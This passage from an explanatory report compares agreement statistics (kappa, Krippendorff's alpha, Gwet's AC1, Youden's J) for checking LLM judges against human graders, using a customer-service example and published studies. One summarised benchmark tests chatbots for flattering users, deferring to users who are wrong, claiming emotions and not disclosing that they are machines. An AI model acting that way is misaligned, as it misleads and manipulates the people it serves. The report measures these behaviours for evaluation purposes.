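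Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own failure rate, while alpha uses the pooled rate, so the two can differ when one rater is stricter. Suppose two managers grade 100 sessions, both failing 40 and both passing 30. If each of them fails 15 of the other 30, kappa is 0.39. If one manager fails all 30, kappa rises to 0.44, because raters with such different failure rates would agree less often by chance. Alpha is 0.40 in both cases. Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa because a consistent difference in strictness is a sign of unreliable labels and shouldn't raise the score. Alpha doesn't reveal the difference either, so the managers would have to compare their failure counts, 40 and 70, to find it.

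**Gwet's AC1.** The statistician Kilem Gwet argues that raters don't guess on every session. In AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter from Gwet's handbook, only hard cases produce random verdicts, and on those a rater is equally likely to choose either label. Nobody knows which cases are hard, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the raters use the two labels. If π is the average failure rate of the two raters, the estimated share is 4π(1 − π). Half of the random verdicts lead to agreement, which gives

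chance agreement = 2π(1 − π)

AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the shop's table, π is 0.105 and AC1's chance agreement is 0.188, far below the chance agreement of 0.812 under kappa. AC1 is therefore (0.91 − 0.188) / (1 − 0.188), or 0.89. The judge that passes everything scores slightly higher than the real judge (0.8895 against 0.8892).

### Treating the human as the reference

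Kappa, alpha and AC1 treat the raters as equals, so swapping the head's verdicts with the judge's wouldn't change any of them. That suits a comparison between two managers. But when the shop checks a judge, it uses the head's verdicts as the standard and needs to know whether the judge's mistakes are wrong passes or wrong fails.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of human-labelled failures that the judge also fails, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of human-labelled passes that it also passes:

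TPR = 12/20 = 0.60

TNR = 170/180 = 0.94

Youden's J combines the two:

J = TPR + TNR − 1 = 0.54

J has no separate correction for chance, but it is still 0 for any judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the session. Such a judge fails good and bad sessions at the same rate, so its TPR equals 1 − TNR. The table compares the real judge with the one that passes everything.

| Measure | Judge in the example | Judge that passes everything |
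|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| TPR | 0.60 | 0 |
| TNR | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Youden's J | 0.54 | 0 |

Papers differ on which label they call positive. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes judges with a true positive rate (TPR) above 96% and a true negative rate below 25%. In that paper, "positive" means that the output was correct, so these judges caught fewer than a quarter of the wrong outputs. Under this report's definitions, their TPR was below 25%.

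Mistakes in the reference labels also distort TPR and TNR. If the head overlooked a request for a person in three of the 10 sessions that the judge seems to have failed wrongly, there are really 23 failures and the judge catches 15 of them, so its TPR is 0.65 and its TNR is 0.96.

### Several raters and missing labels

Cohen's kappa compares two raters, while Fleiss's kappa is used for three or more. Its observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree on a session, averaged over all sessions. Its expected agreement is calculated from the raters' pooled verdicts, so Hayes and Krippendorff describe Fleiss's kappa as an extension of Scott's pi, an older measure, rather than of Cohen's kappa.

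Suppose three managers grade 50 sessions. All three fail 5 sessions and pass 38. In 3 sessions, two managers choose fail, and in the other 4, only one does. Every pair of managers agrees on the 43 unanimous sessions, and one pair out of three agrees on each of the 7 split sessions. Average agreement is therefore (43 + 7/3) / 50, or 0.907. A sixth of the 150 verdicts are fails, so the agreement expected by chance is (1/6)² + (5/6)², or 0.722. Fleiss's kappa is 0.66. Alpha, which adds a small correction for sample size, is 0.67.

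Unlike the usual formula for Fleiss's kappa, alpha works when some labels are missing. It uses only the sessions with at least two verdicts. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles but supplied only 159 of the 200 possible ratings, which left 239 of the 400 possible pairs of ratings. If the head grades all 200 sessions and the shop's second manager grades a random 50, alpha is calculated from those 50 alone.

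This is harmless if verdicts are missing at random, but if managers skip the sessions they find confusing, alpha will reflect only the easier ones and be too high.

The shop should report the managers' agreement with one another and then compare the judge with their agreed labels, rather than add the judge to the panel and report a single figure. If a judge that passes everything joined the three managers above, alpha would fall from 0.67 to 0.41. Someone who saw only the 0.41 might think that all four raters agreed moderately well, when the three managers agreed fairly well and the judge simply passed everything.

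### When failures are rare

Kappa depends on how common failures are as well as on how good the judge is. With prevalence p (the share of outputs that fail) and q for the share that the judge fails, kappa and J are related as follows:

κ = 2p(1 − p)J / (p(1 − q) + q(1 − p))

When half of the outputs fail, kappa equals J. In the table, the judge's TPR stays at 0.60 and its TNR at 0.944, and only the prevalence changes.

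| Outputs that fail | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Youden's J | Judge's fails that are real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 92% |
| 25% | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 78% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 55% |
| 2% | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 18% |

For this judge, kappa changes little between 50% and 10%, then drops sharply below 10%. Raw agreement and AC1 rise with each row of the table, even though the judge gets no better at recognising a failure.

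The last column shows why kappa drops. In 1,000 sessions with a 2% failure rate, 20 are failures, and the judge catches 12 of them. It also wrongly fails about 54 of the 980 good sessions, so only 12 of the 66 sessions it fails (18%) are real failures.

The low kappa reflects a real problem. A judge that was useful when one session in ten failed becomes tiresome when only one in fifty does, because most of its alarms are false. But it is easy to misread kappas when comparing two datasets, since judges with identical TPR and TNR might have a kappa of 0.25 on one product and 0.54 on another. As the shop improves its assistant, the judge's kappa will tend to fall even if the judge doesn't change.

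### The dispute over kappa

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti presented the standard complaints about kappa as two paradoxes. Raters can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa when one label is rare. Kappa can also rise when raters give failing verdicts at different rates, as it did for the two managers above.

People object to these low values because kappa can be near or below 0 even when raters almost always agree. Suppose two managers grade 200 sessions and each fails one session, but not the same one. They agree on 198 of 200, yet kappa is slightly below 0. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a similar table, in which the raters agree on only one of the two labels. Kappa is negative there, while AC1 stays close to the raw agreement. This can also happen with real data. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013)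 compared the two measures on interviews with 67 patients about personality disorders, and some of its results have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of almost 0.9. Gwet is a coauthor of that paper.

Gwet attributes the problem to how kappa defines chance agreement. Kappa's formula for expected agreement assumes that the raters could have been guessing on every case, but most cases are easy. If a customer asks for her tracking number and gets it, two managers who pass the session aren't agreeing by luck.

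Vach and Gerke (2023) defend kappa in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*. They point out that AC1 subtracts 2π(1 − π) for chance agreement, but this is the probability that two independent raters with the same failure rate would *disagree*. As one label becomes rarer, AC1 therefore subtracts less, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. They give the example of two raters who both use one label 90% of the time and overlap as little as possible. In the shop example, this would mean that each manager fails 10% of sessions and they never fail the same one. They still agree on 80% of sessions, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11.

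They also note that Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased depends on Gwet's own definition of the true value, so we should expect AC1 to come closer to that value.

For the shop, kappa's defenders have the better argument. Gwet is right that the managers aren't guessing when they pass the easy sessions, but those passes were expected without a test. The shop grades sessions to find failures, and AC1 doesn't distinguish a judge that finds 12 of 20 failures from one that finds none. In the case with two failures among 200 sessions, though, the kappa near 0 doesn't show that the managers are bad at grading, because the sample contained almost nothing they could disagree about. They need a sample with more failures rather than a different formula.

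*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends reporting agreement separately for each label, which avoids the question of chance. Agreement on failures is twice the number of outputs that both raters failed, divided by the total number of fails they gave, which is 24/42, or 0.57. For passes, it is 340/358, or 0.95. Reporting both figures makes it clear that the head and the judge agree much more about passes than about failures. The judge that passes everything would score 0 on failures. The figure for failures is the same as the F1 score, a common measure in machine learning, and like kappa it falls as failures become rarer.

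### Choosing a judge with Youden's J

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that teams should choose judges by Youden's J. It recommends reporting J as balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, because people find a scale from 0 to 1 easier to read. Youden's J and balanced accuracy always rank judges in the same order. The shop's judge has a balanced accuracy of 0.77.

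Their argument starts from what a judge is for. Most teams want to know whether one version of a product fails more often than another. If x is the true failure rate, the judge will report

y = TPR × x + (1 − TNR) × (1 − x)

When the true rate changes by Δx, the reported rate changes by

Δy = (TPR + TNR − 1) × Δx = J × Δx

Suppose a new version of the assistant cuts the true failure rate from 10% to 6%. The shop's judge reports a drop from 11.0% to 8.8%, which is 2.2 points, or 54% of the real 4-point drop. A judge with a J of 0.9 would have reported a drop of 3.6 points.

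Collot and colleagues reject kappa and alpha because these measure consistency between two raters, while a team choosing a judge wants accuracy against a known answer. They consider correction for chance irrelevant when the truth is known. This is reasonable when the labels are close to certain, but when two managers interpret a criterion differently, the "truth" is one manager's verdict. A TPR of 0.60 may then be due as much to the rubric as to the judge. The shop should measure the managers' agreement with kappa or alpha before it trusts a TPR calculated from either manager's labels.

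One of their two real examples compares judges on 1,000 outputs, of which 8.3% were violations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Good outputs wrongly failed, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 score | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge B scores higher than judge A on raw agreement and F1, but lower on J. Judge B also scores higher on kappa, which Collot and colleagues didn't report but which can be calculated from their counts.

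They call A the correct choice, but A is better only if missing a violation is worse than four false alarms, because it catches 16 more violations and wrongly fails 64 more good outputs. J gives equal weight to a point of TPR and a point of TNR, but when 10% of outputs fail, a point of TNR covers nine times as many outputs. Ranking judges by J therefore treats a missed failure as nine times as bad as a false alarm, or 49 times as bad when 2% of outputs fail. A shop might well accept that weighting when the failure is an injured customer never reaching a person, but not when it is a rude reply.

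The argument from Δy also leaves out noise. A judge that preserves more of a difference can still be worse at detecting it if its verdicts vary more. The number of outputs needed to detect a small change is proportional to q(1 − q)/J², where q is again the share of outputs that the judge fails. In the example above, the two judges need almost the same number. In the paper's other example, with a 20% failure rate, judge A has a TPR of 0.25 and a TNR of 0.975, and judge B has a TPR of 0.20 and never fails a good output. Collot and colleagues prefer A, whose J is 0.225, compared with 0.20 for B. But B's verdicts vary less because it has no false alarms, so A would need about a third more outputs to detect the same change.

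Their simulation does include this noise, and J still performed best of the measures tested. Each of 100,000 scenarios had three simulated judges and five simulated models with failure rates between 1% and 50%. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy picked the one that ranked the models best in 75% of scenarios, compared with 71% for macro F1, 68% for raw agreement and 62% for ordinary F1. The researchers didn't test kappa. They also drew each judge's TPR and false alarm rate at random from the whole range between 0 and 1, so many of the judges were no better than chance. Noise matters more when a team is choosing between three decent prompts, because the differences between them are smaller.

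The most important assumption is that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on every system it grades. Collot and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the assumption can be badly wrong. Fiedler had two judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for the other's, but on biology its J was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. The other judge, Mistral Large, had a similar gap on biology (0.09 and 0.38). With gaps that large, a difference in reported failure rates could come entirely from the judge. The shop should therefore label some sessions from each version of the assistant it wants to compare, and calculate TPR and TNR separately for each version.

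Choosing judges by J is a reasonable default for comparing versions, but the shop should always report TPR and TNR alongside it. A judge with a TPR of 0.94 and a TNR of 0.60 has the same J as the judge in the example. In 1,000 sessions with 100 failures, it would catch 94 of the failures and wrongly fail 360 good sessions.

### Conventional cut-offs

People who calculate a kappa usually want to know whether it is good enough. The most popular answer comes from J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who attached labels to ranges of kappa in 1977:

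| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch had no data showing that research with a kappa above 0.61 turned out better than research with a lower kappa. They wanted benchmarks for discussing a worked example about the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis, and they acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. Other statisticians divided the scale differently. AgreeStat's *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* describes a scale by Joseph Fleiss on which anything below 0.40 is poor and anything above 0.75 is excellent, and one by Douglas Altman that merges Landis and Koch's lowest categories.

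Krippendorff's thresholds for alpha are stricter. He advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. These thresholds come from a policy that he and several colleagues adopted in the 1960s for a study of violence on television. They are a sensible warning against using unreliable labels, but they weren't derived from a calculation either.

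The shop's judge scores 0.52, which is therefore "moderate" by Landis and Koch's scale and too low to use by Krippendorff's. The three managers who graded 50 sessions have an alpha of 0.666, which is 0.001 below Krippendorff's lower threshold. If one manager changed a fail to a pass on a session the other two had passed, alpha would be 0.70.

The labels are even less suitable for other statistics. Vach and Gerke warn against using them for AC1. For example, the judge that passes everything has an AC1 of 0.89, which would count as "almost perfect".

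Some researchers instead use agreement among people as the benchmark for a judge. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, call the mapping from kappa to verbal labels arbitrary and compare the judge's agreement with that among experts on the same question. Experts' agreement varied so much across the 21 questions, from a weighted kappa of 0.11 to 0.84, that no single cut-off would have suited them all. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, still quote Landis and Koch's labels, but they call a judge "human-like" if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another.

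This is a better standard, but a poor judge can meet it if the managers agree poorly because the rubric is vague. Matching the managers also isn't enough if they miss too many failures for the shop's purposes.

University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment. The shop can apply this by setting a limit on each kind of mistake. It might let the judge miss at most one failure in five and wrongly fail at most one good session in twenty. With 100 failures in 1,000 sessions, that allows up to 20 missed failures and 45 false alarms. The manager who has to read the false alarms can tell whether 45 is too many, but she couldn't tell that from a kappa of 0.6.

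### Sampling error

The judge's TPR of 0.60 comes from only 20 failures. Another 20 might have given 0.45 or 0.75. A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the result, and Wilson's formula works well for small samples:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed rate, n is the number of outputs it is calculated from, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For TPR, n is the number of human-labelled failures, and for TNR it is the number of human-labelled passes, not the total of 200 sessions in either case.

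| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 failures caught | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 45 of 50 failures caught | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 20 of 20 failures caught | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 170 of 180 passes confirmed | 94% | 90% to 97% |

The shop knows the TNR to within a few percentage points, but it can't tell whether the judge catches well under half of all failures or more than three quarters. Even a judge that catches all 20 failures in a sample could miss one in seven overall. For that sample, the simpler textbook formula, r ± z√(r(1 − r)/n), would give an interval of 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies no uncertainty.

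The combined measures are just as uncertain. J is 0.54, with an interval of about 0.33 to 0.73. Kappa is 0.52, with an interval of about 0.33 to 0.71, which runs from "fair" to "substantial". This is why AgreeStat objects to choosing a label from a point estimate. With two raters, two labels and only 10 cases, a coefficient of 0.50 isn't significantly different from zero.

Hayes and Krippendorff argue that checking whether alpha is significantly above zero is the wrong test, since labels can be far better than chance and still too unreliable to use. They prefer to estimate the probability that alpha is below the minimum a project needs. In their newspaper example, alpha was 0.76. The probability that the true value was below 0.70 was about 1%, but the probability that it was below 0.80 was 95%.

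They calculated this by bootstrapping, drawing thousands of new samples from the data and recalculating alpha for each one. Fiedler uses the same technique for J. Hayes and Krippendorff redrew individual pairs of verdicts, but the shop should redraw whole sessions, because verdicts on the same session aren't independent. Gwet, in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, warns that the variance several statistics packages report for Fleiss's kappa is not valid for confidence intervals.

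When two judges grade the same sessions, only the sessions where they differ help show which is better. Suppose a judge with a revised prompt catches 15 of the 20 failures, up from 12 with the old prompt. If the new judge catches four failures that the old one missed, and misses one that the old one caught, the split is four to one. If the judges were equally good, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen 38% of the time.

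All these intervals assume that the labels are correct and that the sessions are a random sample of the ones the shop cares about. If the head's standard drifted halfway through, the interval won't reflect it.

### Adding failures to the sample

Narrowing the interval for TPR requires more failures, and a random sample contains few of them when the failure rate is low. To find 50 failures, the head of customer service would have to grade about 500 sessions if 10% of sessions fail, and about 2,500 if 2% fail. Many teams therefore oversample failures, collecting a set in which failures are more common than in real use.

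A sample of 200 labels with 100 failures and 100 passes gives a much more precise estimate of TPR. If the judge catches 60 of the 100 failures, the interval is 50–69%, compared with 39–78% before. The interval for TNR widens only a little, from 90–97% to about 88–97%.

Oversampling failures doesn't in itself change TPR, TNR or J, because each rate is calculated only from sessions that humans gave the same label. It does change measures that pool the two groups. When the failure rate in the sample rises from 10% to 50%, the judge's raw agreement falls from 0.91 to 0.77 and its AC1 from 0.89 to 0.56, while the share of its fails that are real rises from 55% to 92%. Kappa moves only from 0.52 to 0.54, but it would have doubled if the failure rate had started at 2%. The shop should use the measured TPR and TNR to calculate these pooled measures for the failure rate it expects in real use.

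Failures are hard to find because nobody knows which sessions failed until somebody has graded them. Collot and colleagues mention this as one reason sets of human labels are usually lopsided. Throwing away passes to balance a finished set wastes labels the shop has already paid for. Duplicating failures adds no information, so a narrower interval calculated from copied sessions would overstate the precision of the estimate.

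If a human grades sessions the judge failed at a higher rate than sessions it passed, TPR (the share of real failures the judge catches) and TNR (the share of real passes it passes) need to be corrected for the uneven sampling. Suppose the judge has graded 2,000 sessions, failing 220 and passing 1,780. A human grades all 220 that it failed and a random tenth of those it passed, or 178. She finds 120 real failures in the first group and 8 in the second. Calculated directly, TPR is 120/128, or 94%, and TNR is 170/270, or 63%. Both are badly wrong because each session from the second group stands for ten, so the 8 missed failures represent about 80. The corrected TPR is 120/200, or 60%, and the corrected TNR is 1,700/1,800, or 94%.

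The correction works only if she recorded how she chose the sessions. It also makes the result depend heavily on those 8 sessions. If she had happened to find 4 of them, the estimate would have been 75%. The interval therefore has to account for the weights, which the plain Wilson formula doesn't do.

Other shortcuts collect unrepresentative failures. A search for "speak to a human" will find customers who asked plainly, and a judge will do better on them than on a customer who asks whether there is "anybody there". Invented sessions also tend to be too easy to judge. A TPR measured on such a set reflects the judge's performance on failures that were easy to find, so the shop should check it against the failures in a smaller random sample, even if there are only a dozen.

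## How well models agree with people

The judge in the last set of examples had a kappa of 0.52 with the head of customer service. Published kappas range from almost 0 to a perfect 1.00 and can vary widely even within a single study. On clear yes/no criteria, the best judges agree with people almost as well as people agree with one another. But the same judge can agree with people far less on a different criterion or kind of text, so a published kappa is a poor guide to how well a judge will agree with people on the shop's sessions.

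### Results on yes/no criteria

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or by failing to disclose that they are machines. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decides whether a reply breaks one stated requirement. Six people labelled 90 replies to check the judge, two per reply. The judge agreed with the individual annotators in 86.7% of 180 comparisons (kappa 0.71). The two annotators agreed with each other on 88.9% of the replies (kappa 0.76).

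The annotators disagreed on 10 of the 90 replies. The judge could match only one of them on each of those, so its highest possible score was 94.4%. The published figures imply that the judge agreed with the annotators on 73 of the other 80 replies, or 91%.

A second study of 180 new replies, with 20 for each of nine requirements, was less favourable. Kappa between the two annotators was 0.73, compared with 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-5.4. On the 156 replies where the annotators agreed, Claude matched their verdict 87% of the time, Gemini 84% and GPT-5.4 75%. The table shows raw agreement for six of the requirements.

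| What the reply must not do | Two annotators | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a personal life | 95% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Claim to have emotions | 85% | 92.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Imitate casual human speech | 75% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| Defer to a user who is wrong | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Flatter the user | 90% | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| Prolong the conversation needlessly | 95% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 57.5% |
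| All nine requirements | 86.7% | 82.2% | 79.4% | 71.7% |

With only 20 replies per requirement, any single figure could be far from the true rate. (If two people agree on 18 of 20 replies, the 95% interval runs from 70% to 97%.) But all three judges were at least 20 points below the annotators on flattery, which suggests that the models didn't recognise excessive praise the way people did. So the shop can't assume that a criterion its managers find easy will be easy for a judge. The annotators belonged to the researchers' group, so they may have agreed with each other more than strangers would have.

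*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* covers the risk that model replies could harm users with psychosis. Two people graded 64 replies on seven yes/no criteria, giving 448 verdicts each, and agreed with a kappa of 0.80. They then settled their disagreements to produce the reference labels. The kappa with those labels was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.56 for Kimi K2.

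Kappa varied much more by criterion, from 0.34 on Kimi's worst criterion to 1.00 for Gemini on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. A majority vote of the three judges did worst on whether a reply embellished the user's delusion, also with a kappa of 0.34. Checking for a referral means looking for one piece of advice, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a reply embellishes a delusion or just sympathizes with the user.

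Comparing Gemini's 0.75 with the human figure of 0.80 makes Gemini seem closer to human performance than it is. Discussing the disagreements should have removed some of the raters' careless errors, and labels with fewer errors are easier for a good judge to match. The raters also had no clinical training, only guidance from clinicians. Their agreement shows they understood the written criteria in the same way, but clinicians might have understood them differently.

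OpenAI compared a model grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians on HealthBench, its benchmark of health conversations. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as a typical physician did, though physicians often disagreed with one another about the same replies.

Newer judges still often disagree with people when a verdict depends on professional judgment. On the 190 items that *MA-Bench* used to compare judges with expert planners, GPT-5.6 had a kappa of 0.54, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.43 and Claude Opus 5 0.34. Pairs of experts averaged 0.43. Softening the rules in GPT-5.6's prompt lowered its kappa to 0.46, almost as much as switching to Gemini did. Revising the rubric could have fitted it to these items, but GPT-5.6 still had a kappa of 0.51 on the 137 items that the last revision didn't touch.

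### Doing better than the human baseline

*MA-Bench* describes the experts' agreement with one another as a ceiling for the judge, but GPT-5.6 exceeded it. An accurate judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two managers are each right about 90% of sessions and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of sessions, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A judge that was always right would agree with each manager on 90%. Agreement between people is still a useful comparison.

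A judge can also exceed the human figure for worse reasons, such as making the same mistakes as most people. Han and colleagues leave both explanations open in the largest of these comparisons, which tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers to factual questions. Three trained annotators gave each answer no credit, half credit or full credit, and both the annotators and the judges were given the correct answer. The annotators' average kappa was 0.801. The table shows results for some of the judges.

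| Judge | Average kappa with the three annotators |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.812 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.806 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.768 |
| GPT-4o | 0.728 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 0.720 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.005 |

Han and colleagues call four judges "super-consistent" because they agreed with the annotators unusually well. They suggest that these judges may be more reliable than a single person, or may miss subtleties that lead people to differ. The label is fragile because it depends on how much agreement varied among just three pairs of annotators. One judge with a kappa of 0.804 received it, while GPT-4.5, with 0.806, did not.

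These high figures don't apply to the handoff criterion, because comparing an answer with a known correct one is easier than deciding whether a customer has asked for a person. The annotators had also passed a 350-task pilot that required 80% accuracy, which probably raised their agreement with one another.

### The same judge on different material

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviews 134 studies that used model judges on medical tasks. In the ten studies whose kappas it compares, kappa between model judges and experts ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. Raw agreement in thirteen studies ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. These are good results, though researchers whose judge performed poorly may have been less likely to publish.

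In one of the reviewed studies, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. Testing only on the original concepts would have missed this weakness. The shop could run a similar test by editing sessions so that they look right but aren't. For example, the assistant might write "I've passed you to a colleague" without opening a transfer. If the judge fails the original bad sessions but passes the edited ones, it is probably reacting to familiar wording rather than checking the log.

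A judge can also agree less with people on text written by a model than on text written by a person. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared judges with one author's labels on 100 items from humanitarian situation reports, half of them written by professionals and half by models. Gemini 3.7 Flash's kappa was 0.86 on the professional reports and 0.73 on the machine-written ones. GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 0.76 to 0.47. With only 50 items in each half, the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but anyone who tested Luna on the professional reports alone would have overestimated its agreement on the machine-written ones. The shop should therefore test its judge on sessions with the assistant rather than on old conversations between customers and human staff.

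The same study's plan required agreement of at least 0.7 but did not specify which statistic. All four judges met this threshold on raw agreement, but only Gemini met it on kappa.

Sometimes a model judge agrees poorly with people because it is stricter. Experts gave a median fluency score of 5 out of 5 to 86% of the 1,600 summaries in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026). A judge that always answered 5 would have matched them 86% of the time, but Gemma 3 matched them on 13% and Qwen 3.5 on 25%, usually because they gave lower scores. Both models' rankings still agreed somewhat with the experts', with rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30. Clearer examples of what deserves a 5 might fix part of the problem, but the correlations are too low for strictness to be the only cause.

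The choice of statistic explains some of the other differences between studies. In *RECITE* (2026), a benchmark on revising eligibility criteria, ten experts rated 160 items. GPT-4o's agreement with them had a kappa of 0.69 for scores from 0 to 4 and 0.29 for acceptable/unacceptable verdicts. The 0.69 is a *weighted* kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, so the two figures aren't comparable. The second figure is also very imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.29.

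Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it can be high even when graders often choose different levels. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the model judge had a weighted kappa of 0.84 with the combined labels of five experts on a five-level score, but it gave exactly the same level only two thirds of the time. On the rubric's pass/fail checks, the judge matched the experts 92% of the time, with an ordinary kappa of 0.82. Kappa between pairs of experts on those checks ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, so the judge agreed with the experts about as well as the least consistent pair of experts agreed with each other.

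### When models agree with one another

Checking a model judge against a second model can overstate how well the judge agrees with people. In *KoAGE* (2026), a test of how well models handle new Korean words, people labelled how 300 words had been formed, for instance by blending two words or abbreviating one. Claude Opus 5 matched the human labels on 80.3% of the words (kappa 0.74) and GPT-5.6 Sol on 79.7% (0.73), while the two models matched each other on 89% (0.85).

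If the models had made their mistakes independently, they would have agreed on at most about 68% of the words. The published percentages imply that both models gave the same label, different from the people's, on between 28 and 43 of the 300 words. Each model disagreed with the people on about 60 words, so the two shared roughly half or more of those disagreements. Many of them involved blends and abbreviations. The human labels may be wrong in some cases, but the second model's agreement with the first wouldn't have helped identify which.

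Models share mistakes because they are trained in similar ways on much of the same text. Li and colleagues warn that a GPT judge may miss errors in medical text written by a GPT model, because neither model detects them. In that case, agreement between the two models reflects a shared weakness.

Shared mistakes also limit what a team gains by letting several judges vote. If three judges are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 90% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. In the second case, the judges also agree on every output. In the psychosis study, the majority of the three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human labels, slightly below the 0.75 that Gemini reached alone. The two weaker judges may have outvoted the better one.

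Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found that models can also agree on one side of a real dispute. Three qualified examiners and 26 models each marked the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam from 0 to 10. All of them had the question, the official marking rules and a reference answer. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro).

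The whole gap came from the five answers to one question. On the other ten answers, alpha was 0.75 for both the examiners and the models. In three of the five disputed answers, the candidate reached the correct conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. The marking rules don't cover such answers. Two examiners treated the reasoning as good and gave scores of 6 to 8, while the third treated it as unusable and gave 1 or 2.

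Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers about the same scores as the two more lenient examiners, and three scored between the lenient and strict examiners. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.3, came near the strict examiner, and it didn't do so consistently. The models' high agreement therefore shows that nearly all of them read an unclear rule in the same way, not that they mark more accurately than examiners.

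A strict examiner outnumbered two to one could be wrong, but with only three examiners, a different panel might have had a strict majority. There is no sign that the models would have graded differently in that case. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also point out that choosing a judge by its agreement with this panel rules out a strict judge without settling whether the strict reading is correct.

Agreement about rankings is even weaker evidence. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as the judge barely changed the order of the 26 chatbots, although GPT-5.4 had a kappa of only 0.44 with people. Rankings can stay stable because many wrong verdicts cancel out over thousands of checks or affect every chatbot equally. Rankings on *MA-Bench* were also similar under different judges, but the scores differed. GPT-6 Astra's plans scored 0.53 when GPT-5.6 was the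 judge, 0.60 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.64 with Claude Opus 5. If a company required a score of 0.6 before using a model, its choice of judge would decide whether GPT-6 Astra passed.

### What predicts agreement

Judges tend to agree with people more when a criterion can be checked against something specific. In *KoAGE*, judge and human verdicts agreed on 91% of single-word answers (kappa 0.85) but only 72% of definitions (kappa 0.57). Li and colleagues report 89% agreement on whether individual statements in hospital summaries were supported, and 73% on the quality of mental-health counselling. Agreement on the psychosis criteria follows the same pattern.

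This is good news for the handoff criterion, at least in its later drafts, because checking the log for a transfer is as easy as checking a reply for a referral. Whether the customer asked for a person is sometimes as hard to judge as the definitions, so the shop should measure the judge's agreement with people separately on sessions where the request is indirect.

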